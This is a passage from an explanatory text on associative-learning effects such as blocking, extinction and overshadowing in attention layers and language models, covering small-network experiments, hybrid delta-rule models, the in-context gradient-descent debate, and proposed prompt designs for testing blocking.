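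The formula assumes that the key for A and B together is the sum of their separate keys. This is exactly true if each cue has its own entries in the key, as in the example above. Qiao calls this an elementary-feature encoding. In a dense encoding, each cue is a random pattern across all the entries. Dense cues overlap slightly, but the overlap alone has little effect on the index, which is 0.944.

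Rescaling the combined key matters much more. Many delta-rule layers rescale every key to length 1 to keep the updates stable. The sum of two perpendicular keys of length 1 has length √2, so rescaling divides it by √2. After A's training, the pair predicts only 0.942/√2 = 0.67 of the outcome, and the remaining third is error that drives learning about B. The predicted blocking index is also 0.67, and Qiao's simulation gave 0.672. Even if A predicted the outcome perfectly, the index under these conditions could not exceed 1/√2, about 0.71.

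### Blocking in trained networks

A trained network learns how to turn its input into keys, values and queries, so none of these assumptions has to hold. Qiao trained networks with one or two attention layers, vectors of 128 numbers, and four heads (parts of a layer that each keep their own memory). The networks lacked the feed-forward blocks that ordinary transformers have between attention layers, so any effect had to come from attention.

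During training, each network received sets of 4 to 16 random cue–outcome pairs and had to produce the outcome that went with a given cue. The training data included no blocking or extinction procedures. Qiao then froze the weights and put the trials of each conditioning experiment in the network's input, as one would put them in a language model's prompt.

Qiao measured blocking in two ways. The first uses the cosine between the network's output and the outcome, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The blocking index compares this cosine for B in the blocked and control conditions. The second is a summation test, in which Qiao first paired another cue, G, with a different outcome, W, and then presented B and G together. The output should point towards W if B has no strength, and between W and B's own outcome if the network has learned to associate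 B with that outcome.

The table compares layers that use fixed vectors with trained one-layer networks. Extinction is the percentage of the learned response that disappears. Qiao designed PH-attention based on a theory by the psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall. It raises the learning rate for cues whose recent outcomes have been surprising.

| Layer | Blocking, fixed vectors | Blocking, trained: cosine | Blocking, trained: summation | Extinction, fixed vectors | Extinction, trained |
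|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (contiguity) | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0% | 0% |
| Linear attention with fading | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.040 | 18% | 1% |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 0.942 | 0.084 | 0.103 | 97% | 96% |
| PH-attention | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.123 | 100% | 76% |
| Softmax attention | 0.000 | – | 0.014 | 50% | 99% |

The two error-correcting layers showed more blocking than the others on both measures. Better memory does not explain the difference in blocking, because accuracy on ordinary recall of eight pairs was similar for DeltaNet (0.82) and plain linear attention (0.85). Two-layer networks showed the same ordering, with summation effects of 0.109 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for linear attention. Their cosine results were less consistent, because one of the three DeltaNet networks produced most of the average effect.

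### Why the trained effects look so small

The index of 0.084 is compatible with the derived 0.942 because the two measure different things. The derived index compares the strength of two responses, while the 0.084 index is computed from cosines, which depend only on direction. If B retrieved 0.5 of the outcome in the control condition and 0.03 in the blocked condition, with nothing else in the output, the cosine would be 1 in both conditions and the index computed from it would be 0.

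Qiao suggests that the cosine still detects some blocking because a blocked cue leaves almost no trace. But a missing trace alone should lower the cosine by far more than 8%. The drop may be this small because, as Qiao also observes, the trained networks tend to produce whatever outcome appeared in the context, even for a new cue. A blocking experiment has only one outcome, so the output can point towards it even if B has no strength.

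The summation test avoids the first problem, but its figures are not fractions of 0.942 either. Suppose that G has a strength of 0.94 and that B has a strength of 0.50 if unblocked and 0.03 if blocked, as in the earlier calculations. If the two outcomes are perpendicular, the cosine between the output and W is 0.88 when B is unblocked and 1.00 when it is blocked. Blocking therefore reduces B's strength by 94% but changes the cosine by only 0.12.

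There is also reason to expect weaker blocking in the trained DeltaNet networks, because they rescale their keys and their learned encoding may not represent a pair of cues as the sum of its parts. When Qiao gave two-layer networks dense random cues, the cosine index was near zero for every type of layer. Qiao regards this as a false negative caused by the encoding.

The measurements therefore support the ordering of the layers much better than any particular effect size. Even the ordering is based on few networks, usually three per condition, and the layer with fading scored 0.040 on the summation test, where theory requires zero. But both measures gave the same ordering, and Qiao had derived it before training anything on conditioning.

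### Extinction without an error term

The layers ranked differently on extinction. In trained networks, softmax attention lost 99% of the learned response, slightly more than DeltaNet's 96%, even though softmax attention showed almost no blocking. A researcher who ran only the extinction experiment might conclude that both layers learn from prediction errors.

With fixed vectors, softmax attention lost only 50%, like similarity retrieval without recency weighting. It would have lost two thirds if Qiao had used twice as many extinction trials. Trained networks also receive information about each trial's position, so they may have lost 99% because they give recent trials more weight. Similarity retrieval with recency weighting lost nearly as much in the earlier example.

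In another task, Qiao presented a set of cue–outcome pairs, then paired the same cues with new outcomes and asked for the new ones. Softmax attention scored 1.000, DeltaNet 0.964 and plain linear attention 0.854. When a random vector replaced a fifth of the outcomes, the scores fell to 0.800, 0.767 and 0.680. Correcting errors therefore updates a single memory matrix better than simple addition does, but a layer that keeps every trial separately can do better still.

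Psychologists also look for savings, or faster relearning after extinction. Under the delta rule, Qiao's calculations with fixed vectors showed that one new pairing after extinction gave the old cue 1.06 times the response of a new cue. Extinction had erased the association, so relearning started almost from the beginning. Under plain linear attention the ratio was 11.04, but this was because the original response had never gone away. A high savings ratio is therefore evidence of a hidden memory only if the response disappeared first.

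### The recovery that vanished

In animals, an extinguished response can return after a delay, which a latent-cause learner also predicts. A network has no clock, so Qiao replaced the delay with more trials with other cues. We can work out in advance that a single memory matrix will not show this recovery if the keys of the intervening trials are perpendicular to A's key. Those trials add nothing to A's row of the matrix, so A's response stays the same under the contiguity and delta rules and shrinks further in a layer with fading.

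The proof does not cover softmax attention, overlapping keys or networks with several layers, so Qiao also tested trained networks. Three two-layer DeltaNet networks at first seemed to recover an average of 8.11% of the original response, with one recovering 11.81%.

Two flaws in the test explained this. First, the networks generally tended to produce the outcome that appeared in the context. A response to A after the delay could reflect that tendency instead of a memory of A, so Qiao measured the response to a cue that had never appeared. Second, the longest delays pushed the test beyond any position used in training. The networks learn a separate vector for each position in the input, and the vectors for these later positions still held their random starting values.

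With both flaws corrected, the largest average rise in any of the 20 settings (60 networks in total) was 0.29%. The largest rise in a single network was 1.62%, and in that network the response to the unfamiliar cue rose by 1.19%. The contiguity layers provide no test of recovery because their responses never extinguished.

Subtracting the control cue's response from A's can also make it look as if A has recovered when it hasn't. The subtraction gives an apparent increase of up to 26.5% during the delay, but only because the control response fell faster than A's. An experimenter therefore needs to look at both curves as well as the difference between them.

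These tests cover only recovery after a delay, not the return of a response when the original setting returns.

### Overshadowing measured as a ratio

To test overshadowing, Qiao trained pairs of cues in which one was three times as intense as the other, then compared the responses to the two. With fixed vectors, the strong cue produced 3.04 times the response of the weak cue under all the contiguity rules, 3.12 times under the delta rule and 2.59 times under PH-attention. The ratio for softmax attention was 1.00, because the amounts it retrieves sum to one however intense the cue is.

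In both linear attention and DeltaNet, the update multiplies each cue's gain by its intensity, so the strengths grow in a ratio of 3 to 1 whether the layer stores the whole outcome or only the prediction error. The ratios of about 3 therefore do not show that the cues competed.

The usual experiment compares the weak cue's strength after training in a pair with its strength after training alone. Suppose the intensities are 3 and 1. Under the delta rule, the strengths settle at 0.3 and 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. The weak cue would approach 1 if trained alone, so pairing reduces its strength by nine tenths. Under the contiguity rule, it gains the same amount per trial whether it is paired or alone. This comparison would therefore distinguish the two rules, whereas the ratio of strengths within the pair is 3 to 1 under both.

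### Surprise, memory size and scale

PH-attention can adjust its learning rate for each cue, which might help when some cues are reliable and others are not. With fixed vectors, it worked as intended and updated 1.75 times as fast for a cue with changing outcomes as for a stable one, while DeltaNet updated equally fast for both.

This ability did not improve PH-attention's performance on a task Qiao built to mix stable and changeable cues. PH-attention scored 0.755, compared with DeltaNet's 0.759. Over ten paired runs, the likely range for the difference excluded any advantage larger than about 0.25 percentage points. The trained networks had barely used the mechanism, even though using it was supposed to help, so training may not produce an effect that the update rule makes possible.

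Memory size also complicates conditioning experiments, because a single matrix holds all the associations and they interfere with each other. For linear attention with random cues, the signal-to-noise ratio of a retrieved value is d/(n − 1), where d is the length of the key and n is the number of stored pairs. With keys of 32 numbers, the ratio is 4 for nine pairs and 1 for 33 pairs. Adding unrelated trials can therefore weaken a response without any cue competition, which is a good reason to give the control condition as many trials.

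How much the memory seems to hold also depends on how success is measured. The number of pairs that linear attention could retrieve accurately grew roughly in proportion to the length of the key (measured exponent 1.22), while the number for which it could pick the right outcome from a list grew almost with the square of that length (exponent 1.89). Choosing between "opened" and "stayed shut" resembles the second, easier test. Dividing the memory among more heads made little difference if its total size stayed the same.

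Qiao's networks are far smaller than any useful language model, and their inputs are simpler than text, since each trial is one vector containing both cue and outcome. In a written record about a tavo and a gate, the cue and the outcome are separate tokens with other words between them, so earlier layers would have to combine them before a later layer could store the pair. A large model could also apply a delta rule in its layers without showing blocking in its answers, because a layer predicts one internal vector from another, and its prediction error need not match what a reader would find surprising.

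### Large models with delta-rule layers

Several large open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) now contain delta-rule layers, mainly because these layers save memory. A softmax layer has to keep the keys and values of all the text it may need, whereas a delta-rule layer keeps a matrix of fixed size. Raschka explains in *hybrid attention* that a fixed matrix cannot preserve every token separately, so designers keep some softmax layers that can go back to individual tokens. A common pattern in these hybrid models is three delta-rule layers followed by one softmax layer.

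Most of these hybrids use Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, two close relatives of DeltaNet. Alibaba's Qwen models use Gated DeltaNet. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the version in Qwen3.5 writes the prediction error (the difference between the stored value and the new one) to memory, computes a new learning rate for each token, rescales its keys to length 1 and lets old material fade. Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot AI, also writes the prediction error. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its main change is that each row of the memory matrix has its own rate of fading, whereas Gated DeltaNet has one rate for each head.

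Both match the Rescorla–Wagner equation exactly only when nothing fades. Because they rescale their keys, the 0.71 ceiling on blocking would also apply to a single layer that gave A and B perpendicular keys of equal length and added them together.

The layer counts below come from the Qwen and Kimi model cards and from two collections by Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery* and *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*.

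| Model | Date | Delta-rule layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 2025 | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 2026 | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 48 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | 69 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 | 24 |

Some of these are among the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Kimi (2026) reported that its overall performance trailed only the strongest proprietary models of the time. Qwen's 27-billion-weight model is small enough for many university laboratories to run. The softmax layers in GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro attend to only a selection of earlier tokens, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's selection can include 2,048 tokens, which is enough for a short conditioning experiment.

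Not all hybrid models are error-correcting. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine softmax attention with Mamba-2 layers, and Ling 2.5 uses Lightning Attention. Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention both keep a fixed-size memory that fades, and they add new material without first subtracting a prediction, much like the contiguity rule with fading. Other recent open models, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B, use softmax attention throughout.

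### Matched pairs for a conditioning experiment

Olmo 3 7B and its hybrid version, both from the Allen Institute for AI, are a better pair for studying attention than a Qwen hybrid and a Gemma model, which would reveal little because they also differ in training data and much else. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the design and training of Olmo 3 7B as closely as they could but replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers used softmax attention over a window of 4,096 tokens. A prompt with a few dozen short trials fits inside that window, so every trial remains available to both models.

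Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are closely but not perfectly matched. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion weights and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. Their later training also used somewhat different data and settings, so the versions from the end of the first training stage are the best ones to compare. The hybrid also reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. An experimenter would need to check that both models recall simple cue–outcome pairs equally well before attributing a difference in blocking to the type of layer.

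Merrill and colleagues also let the update's learning rate reach 2, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner model it stays below 1. At a rate above 1, a correction overshoots. If a cue has a strength of 0.6 and the outcome is 1, a rate of 1.5 raises the strength to 1.2. Overshooting lets the layer track things that switch back and forth, but it also means that the blocking formula might not describe even a single layer of this model well.

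*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes an even more tightly controlled comparison, between hybrids with 31.6 billion weights and the same training procedure, number of training tokens and softmax layers. Only the remaining memory layers differed, with one version using Mamba-2 and another Kimi Delta Attention. A blocking experiment on those two would compare a fading contiguity rule with an error-correcting one at a realistic scale, though the softmax layers in both could hide the difference.

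Qiao recommends retesting a model's behaviour whenever its designers replace softmax attention with linear or hybrid layers. If the results from the small networks carry over, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid should both extinguish a learned response, and Olmo Hybrid should show more blocking. Strong blocking in both would suggest a cause other than the delta rule, such as causal reasoning learned from the training text.

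## Whether surprising examples change a language model more

A learner that updates in proportion to its prediction error should change more after a surprising example. Researchers can test this in a large language model with a single sentence, because the model already makes predictions based on its training. Interest in the question grew out of an earlier claim that transformers perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompt.

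### The gradient-descent account

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how the error depends on each weight and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a linear prediction and a squared error, one step on one example is the delta rule.

A linear attention layer can take a gradient step on the examples in its input, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Their input consists of N pairs of an x and a y, followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. Suppose a small linear model with weights W predicts Wx. One gradient step on all the pairs changes W by

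ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate and the bracket is the prediction error. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a layer's weights so that its output for the new x is exactly the change this step would make to the prediction. The layer's own weights stay fixed, and several layers in a row can take several steps. When they trained a one-layer network on random problems of this kind, it arrived at weights equivalent to the ones they had worked out by hand.

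This result doesn't imply blocking. In the trained networks W starts near zero, so the "error" on the first step is y, and the layer adds up products of x and y, just as the contiguity rule does. We can add eight unrelated trials to the control condition of the usual blocking example, so that both groups have sixteen, and set the learning rate to 0.5. After one step B has a strength of 0.25 in both groups, and the blocking index is 0. The index is 0.17 after two steps and approaches 1 with more. Because every step uses all the examples at once, their order makes no difference, and backward blocking is as strong as forward blocking. Many steps of this kind are therefore closer to the Bayesian learner with fixed weights than to Rescorla and Wagner's trial-by-trial rule.

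The networks in these experiments had trained on nothing except the kind of problem they were tested on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that this shows what a transformer can learn to do, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They also calculated that the hand-built solution, at the scale of the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA, would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA's matrices are nothing like that. And a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while LLaMA's answers changed when they shuffled the eight examples in its prompt. (The delta rule also depends on order, so this last argument does not touch it directly. But the answers varied more than they did when Shen and colleagues trained the model's weights on the examples one at a time.)

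Some of the evidence for the account from real language models is weaker than it seemed. Damai Dai and colleagues had reported that examples in a prompt shift a model's internal activity in a similar direction to fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on the same examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found similarity scores about as high in untrained networks, which cannot learn in context.

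### Where the debate stands in 2026

The mathematics still holds, but nobody has shown that ordinary language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Recent theory mostly keeps the simplifications. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the regression problems deliberately leave out the meaning of language, and that the algorithm a network learns depends on its training data. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the idea to prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves models trained on language for future work.

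The proof by Dherin and colleagues that context acts like a change in weights covers standard transformer blocks. They also write this change as a series of gradient steps, but concede that any series of weight changes can be written that way. They recover an ordinary squared error in only one case, a linear attention layer with specially chosen weights. There, the error on each example is computed with the model's initial weights, so earlier examples in the prompt do not reduce it. Such a model would react strongly to an example that was surprising given its training, but it would not show blocking.

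A direct comparison also suggests that fine-tuning and in-context learning differ. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models, either by fine-tuning or by putting example strings in the prompt. The two methods led to similar preferences among strings when the models had only partly learned a language, but the preferences diverged as the models learned it better.

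### The inverse frequency effect

English often allows two ways to describe a transfer. "A girl bought a guy a coffee" is a double-object sentence, and "A girl bought a coffee for a guy" is a prepositional one. People who have just read or heard one structure tend to use it again, which psycholinguists call structural priming. The first sentence is the prime and the one that follows is the target. Priming is stronger when the prime's structure is unusual for its verb, which is called the inverse frequency effect. "Give", for example, usually takes a double object, so a prepositional sentence with "give" primes more strongly than a double-object one. One explanation is that people adjust their expectations about grammar in proportion to their errors. A competing explanation is that a recently used structure stays active in memory for a while, which would make priming equally strong for every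 verb.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for this effect in language models. They measured each model's expectations by its verb bias, which they calculated by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two versions of the same sentence:

bias = P(prepositional) / [P(prepositional) + P(double object)]

They averaged this share over many sentences for each of 22 verbs. A bias of 0.8 means that the model gives the prepositional version 80% of the combined probability. Then they put a prime before a target and calculated the same share for the target. They used 92,400 prime–target pairs with a noun as the recipient and another 92,400 with a pronoun. The prime and target never shared a verb, so a model could not produce the effect by repeating what it had just read about the target's verb.

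Each model's plot shows the target's prepositional share against the prime verb's bias towards the prepositional version, with one line for each type of prime. If learning is error-driven, both lines should slope downwards. A more prepositional verb makes a double-object prime more surprising, so the prime pushes the target further towards the double object. It makes a prepositional prime less surprising, so that prime pushes the target less far towards the prepositional version. A flat line means that surprise makes no difference.

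As a check, they used fine-tuning, which is error-driven by construction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on one prime at a time and then tested the targets without a prompt. Both slopes were negative, but only the slope for double-object primes was clearly below zero.

The table gives the slopes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, when the prime was in the prompt instead, for sentences whose recipient was a pronoun ("A girl bought him a coffee").

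| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 (−0.049 to 0.072) | −0.007 (−0.058 to 0.044) |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.013 (−0.078 to 0.053) | −0.026 (−0.073 to 0.022) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −0.012 (−0.067 to 0.043) | −0.095 (−0.146 to −0.044) |
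| Llama 2 13B | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

All the models showed ordinary priming, but the GPT-2 models showed no reliable inverse frequency effect. The two smaller Llama 2 models showed the effect only after double-object primes, and GPT-3 showed it after both kinds of prime. GPT-3's slope of −0.078 means that the target's prepositional share is about 4 percentage points lower when the prime verb's bias is 0.5 higher.

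When the recipient was a noun, every interval included zero, but the effect may still exist. GPT-3's slopes (−0.064 and −0.145) were no smaller overall, although the verbs were more scattered around the lines. The paper's p-value for the steeper slope is 0.016, which would normally count as significant, even though the reported interval just includes zero.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, and more so in larger models. The size comparison is weak evidence, because the three model families also differ in their training data, and Llama 2 13B had a steeper slope than GPT-3 after double-object primes. The results for GPT-2 small are more informative, because the model showed the effect when it learned from a sentence by gradient descent but not when the sentence was in its prompt.

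### How much of the priming depends on surprise

Comparing the gap between GPT-3's two lines with their slope gives a rough estimate of how much of its priming was error-driven. Suppose a prepositional prime counts as 1, a double-object prime counts as 0, and b is the verb's bias toward the prepositional structure. With a learning rate of η, the delta rule changes the expectation by η(1 − b) after a prepositional prime and by −ηb after a double-object prime. Both changes fall by η as b goes from 0 to 1, and the first is always η larger than the second. So if priming came entirely from the delta rule, the gap between the lines would equal the drop in each line from b = 0 to b = 1.

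GPT-3's lines are 0.18 apart, but their slope is only 0.078. On this simple reading, a little over half of the priming would have occurred regardless of how expected the prime was, as a contiguity rule predicts. The estimate assumes that changes in probability are additive and that the measured verb biases are accurate. Errors in those biases would flatten the slope and make the error-driven part look smaller than it is.

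Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, also found that surprising primes had larger effects in models including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Priming was stronger when the whole prime was less probable and when its verb usually appears in the other structure. But the strongest predictor was whether the prime and target shared words, including small ones like "the" and "to".

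### Changing verb bias inside the model

These experiments measure only a model's output. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) tested whether the model's internal record of verb bias causes the effect. They worked mainly with Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers. They gave it several sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded its internal state, a list of 5,120 numbers, at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged this state over ten such prompts to get a steering vector. Then they presented a target sentence with no prime and added the vector to the model's state at the verb. Among the layers they tested, adding the vector at layer 15 or later produced ordinary priming.

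Next, they found a direction in these vectors that tracked verb bias and moved the vectors along it. Changing every bias to its opposite, for example from 0.8 to 0.2, reversed the slope of the line relating verb bias to the target's structure. Giving all the verbs the same extreme bias made the line almost flat. So the information about verb bias in these vectors affects which structure the model prefers.

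However, the unedited vectors gave a positive slope, the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. A verb that usually takes the prepositional structure pushed the target towards that structure, whichever one the prime had used. This may be partly because the vectors were taken when the model had just read the same verb again and was about to predict what followed it, so its state would naturally include that verb's usual structure.

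The vectors also contained something like a prediction error. Zhou and colleagues defined it as the verb's bias minus 1 for a prepositional prime, or minus 0 for a double-object one. With a bias of 0.8, a double-object prime gives an error of 0.8 and a prepositional prime gives −0.2. They could predict this quantity for verbs left out of the fitting, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. Editing it from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preferences as an error-driven account predicts, but without editing, this quantity did not produce the inverse frequency effect. It also partly reflects which structure the prime had, so editing it changes more than surprise.

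The study therefore supports a causal role for verb bias, but it does not show that the model treats this bias as an expectation and compares it with what it reads. The model could still make that comparison in a normal prompt. The vectors came from one position in the sentence, and the authors caution that other positions or methods might capture what theirs missed. They suggest, but did not test, that the missing part could resemble the implicit weight changes that Dherin and colleagues describe.

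### Surprise without a delta rule

Even a clear inverse frequency effect would not prove that a model computes prediction errors. Jumelet and colleagues point out that human writing contains the same pattern, because people repeat a structure more after an unusual use of it. A model that learned to predict human writing could reproduce the pattern without any error-driven learning from its prompt.

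A Bayesian learner would also show the effect. Suppose one writer in ten uses double objects 90% of the time with any verb, while the rest follow each verb's usual bias. If a sentence has a double object with a verb that the other writers use that way only 20% of the time, the probability that its writer belongs to the first group rises from 10% to 33%. If the other writers use the verb that way 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 11%. The learner therefore assigns a higher probability to further double objects after the more surprising sentence. It does so by weighing two explanations of the text, without correcting a prediction by a fraction of its error.

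To separate the effect of surprise from that of the amount of earlier evidence, an experimenter could hold the surprise constant and vary the evidence. They could write two records about an invented cue, such as the tavo, one with 10 lines and one with 40. The gate would open in half the lines of each record, and both would end with the same 10 lines. They would then add to each record one more line in which the gate opens, and measure how far the model's prediction moves.

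A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 predicts almost the same shift after the short and long records, because anything more than 10 lines back has lost about 97% of its influence. A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior and assumes a fixed probability would shift its estimate by 0.038 after the short record and 0.012 after the long one. Using an invented cue instead of English verbs also means that the model's predictions have to come from the prompt rather than its training, and it makes imitation of human grammar an unlikely explanation.

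The shift alone would not show how the model learns. A plain average over stored trials also moves less as the record grows, and so would retrieval by similarity. A constant shift would not prove a delta rule either, because a Bayesian learner that expects the world to change keeps learning at a steady rate. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), some theoretical constructions for models that read from left to right also have a step size that never shrinks. The experimenter would therefore need to test for backward blocking as well, which the Bayesian learner predicts and the delta rule does not.

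## Testing language models for blocking and overshadowing

Nobody appears to have published a blocking or overshadowing experiment on a large language model. Qiao tested blocking only in networks with one or two layers, and the studies of structural priming measured surprise without making two cues compete for the same outcome. The experiment would need only a short written record and a model whose output probabilities the experimenter can read.

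### A blocking prompt and its controls

In this record, the tavo is cue A, the selk is cue B, and the open gate is the outcome.

> The tavo lit up. The gate opened.
> The mirp lit up. The gate stayed shut.
> The mirp lit up. The gate stayed shut.
> The tavo lit up. The gate opened.
> The mirp and the fip lit up. The gate stayed shut.
> The tavo and the selk lit up. The gate opened.
> The tavo and the selk lit up. The gate opened.
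> The mirp and the fip lit up. The gate stayed shut.
> The selk lit up. The gate

The experimenter records the probability the model assigns to "opened" as the next word. Including the mirp and the fip means that the gate does not open every time and that the number of objects in a line does not predict the outcome. The outcomes also do not simply alternate, because a model could continue that pattern while ignoring the cues.

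A full test needs three more prompts, shown here in shorthand.

| Line | Blocking | Control | Reversed | Reversed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tavo: opened | dorn: opened | mirp, fip: shut | mirp, fip: shut |
| 2 | mirp: shut | mirp: shut | tavo, selk: opened | tavo, selk: opened |
| 3 | mirp: shut | mirp: shut | tavo, selk: opened | tavo, selk: opened |
| 4 | tavo: opened | dorn: opened | mirp, fip: shut | mirp, fip: shut |
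| 5 | mirp, fip: shut | mirp, fip: shut | tavo: opened | dorn: opened |
| 6 | tavo, selk: opened | tavo, selk: opened | mirp: shut | mirp: shut |
| 7 | tavo, selk: opened | tavo, selk: opened | mirp: shut | mirp: shut |
| 8 | mirp, fip: shut | mirp, fip: shut | tavo: opened | dorn: opened |
| Test | selk | selk | selk | selk |

In the control prompts, an unrelated object, the dorn, replaces the tavo wherever the tavo lit up alone, so the gate opens equally often in every prompt. The reversed prompts help to separate the delta rule from the Bayesian learner, because only the Bayesian learner predicts backward blocking. Under the delta rule, two lines about the tavo alone would produce only partial blocking, so a real experiment would use more, perhaps eight.

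The selk accompanies the open gate equally often in all four prompts, so a contiguity rule predicts no difference between a blocking prompt and its control. The distance from the last selk line to the test is also the same in both. That distance is longer in the reversed prompts, and position can have a large effect on a model, so each order needs its own control. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) suggests, from a limited set of 51 templates, that a hint's position in a prompt matters more than its phrasing.

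The experimenter should also end each prompt with a word that has not appeared before, such as "The wib lit up. The gate". Qiao needed this baseline for the small networks, and parts of large models can also repeat an outcome without its cue. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examined attention heads that copy earlier text. When A came before B and A then appeared again, these heads pushed the model towards B. When C replaced the first A, the push was 7–26% as strong, although A had never come before B.

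Suppose the probability of "opened" is 0.40 for the wib, 0.45 for the selk after blocking and 0.80 for the selk in the control. The blocking index is 0.44 if we use these figures directly, but 0.88 if we first subtract the wib's 0.40 from both selk figures. The fip is a second baseline, because it appears as often as the selk but never with an open gate.

### Names, repetitions and cover stories

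Even invented names can have associations for a model, and some split into more tokens than others, so each name should take each role in different runs. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which studies how models combine rules given in a prompt, uses new words for every prompt. Names should also be about equally noticeable. *PALMS* (2026), which describes software for simulating conditioning, notes that salient cues are less likely to be blocked.

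A pilot run can show how many lines a model needs to learn a pairing. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, repeated arbitrary pairs of tokens in the prompts of six open models, then gave the first token and checked whether the model predicted the second. All six reached 90–100% accuracy, but after different numbers of repetitions. Llama 2 7B began to lose accuracy after about 40 repetitions, and Mistral 7B after about 3,000. Each outcome had only one cue, so cues did not compete, but a model must be able to learn such pairs before it can provide a useful test of blocking.

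*PALMS* also simulates a design that compares a blocked cue and a control cue within the same animal. In a prompt, the tavo would first open the gate alone. Later lines would pair the tavo with the selk and two new objects with each other, and the gate would open for both pairs. The experimenter would then compare the selk with one of the new objects. Both cues appear in the same prompt, so its length and the total number of open gates can't explain a difference between them. The order of the pairs still has to vary so that one cue isn't always nearer the test.

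The story around the cues also matters, because two switches that might open a gate are competing explanations, while two symptoms can both be effects of one disease. *Contrasting associative and statistical theories of contingency judgments* describes seven experiments with people that varied whether two causes led to one effect or one cause led to two effects, and whether the causes came before the effects. The Rescorla–Wagner equation does not distinguish causes from effects. A language model test should therefore include lights, foods and software errors as possible causes, and at least one story in which the cues are effects.

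### An overshadowing prompt

The usual overshadowing comparison, between a pair of cues and a single cue, can't distinguish competition from imperfect matching. One remedy is to pair the selk with another object in both prompts. In one prompt, that object is always the tavo. In the other, it is a new object each time, so none of them can become a good predictor. The table gives the strength of the selk after eight successful lines, with the same settings as in the earlier examples. The figures for similarity retrieval include eight unrelated lines in which the gate stays shut.

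| Rule | Always with the tavo | With a new companion each time |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delta rule | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian, fixed weights | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Similarity retrieval | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Under the delta rule, each new companion starts with zero associative strength, so the selk gains strength as if it were trained alone. Under similarity retrieval, every training line matches the test equally imperfectly, so the response should not differ between the prompts. A weaker response to the selk in the first column would therefore be evidence of competition.

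The prompt with changing companions contains more new words, which might affect the model in other ways. To balance this, one prompt can give the mirp changing companions and the selk a constant one, and the other prompt can do the reverse.

### Log-odds, ratings and forced choices

With an open model, the most direct measure is the log-odds of the two outcomes:

ln[P(opened) / P(stayed)]

If "opened" has a probability of 0.6 and "stayed" has 0.2, the log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10. This measure excludes all other continuations. The prompt contains no question that might encourage reasoning about causes.

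The choice between probabilities and log-odds can change the size of an effect. Suppose "opened" has a probability of 0.50 for the wib, 0.95 for the blocked selk and 0.99 for the control selk, with the rest going to "stayed". After subtracting the wib's value, the blocking index is 0.08 in probabilities but 0.36 in log-odds. Shorter records can keep the control probability from getting so close to 1. The experimenter should also choose the scale before seeing the results.

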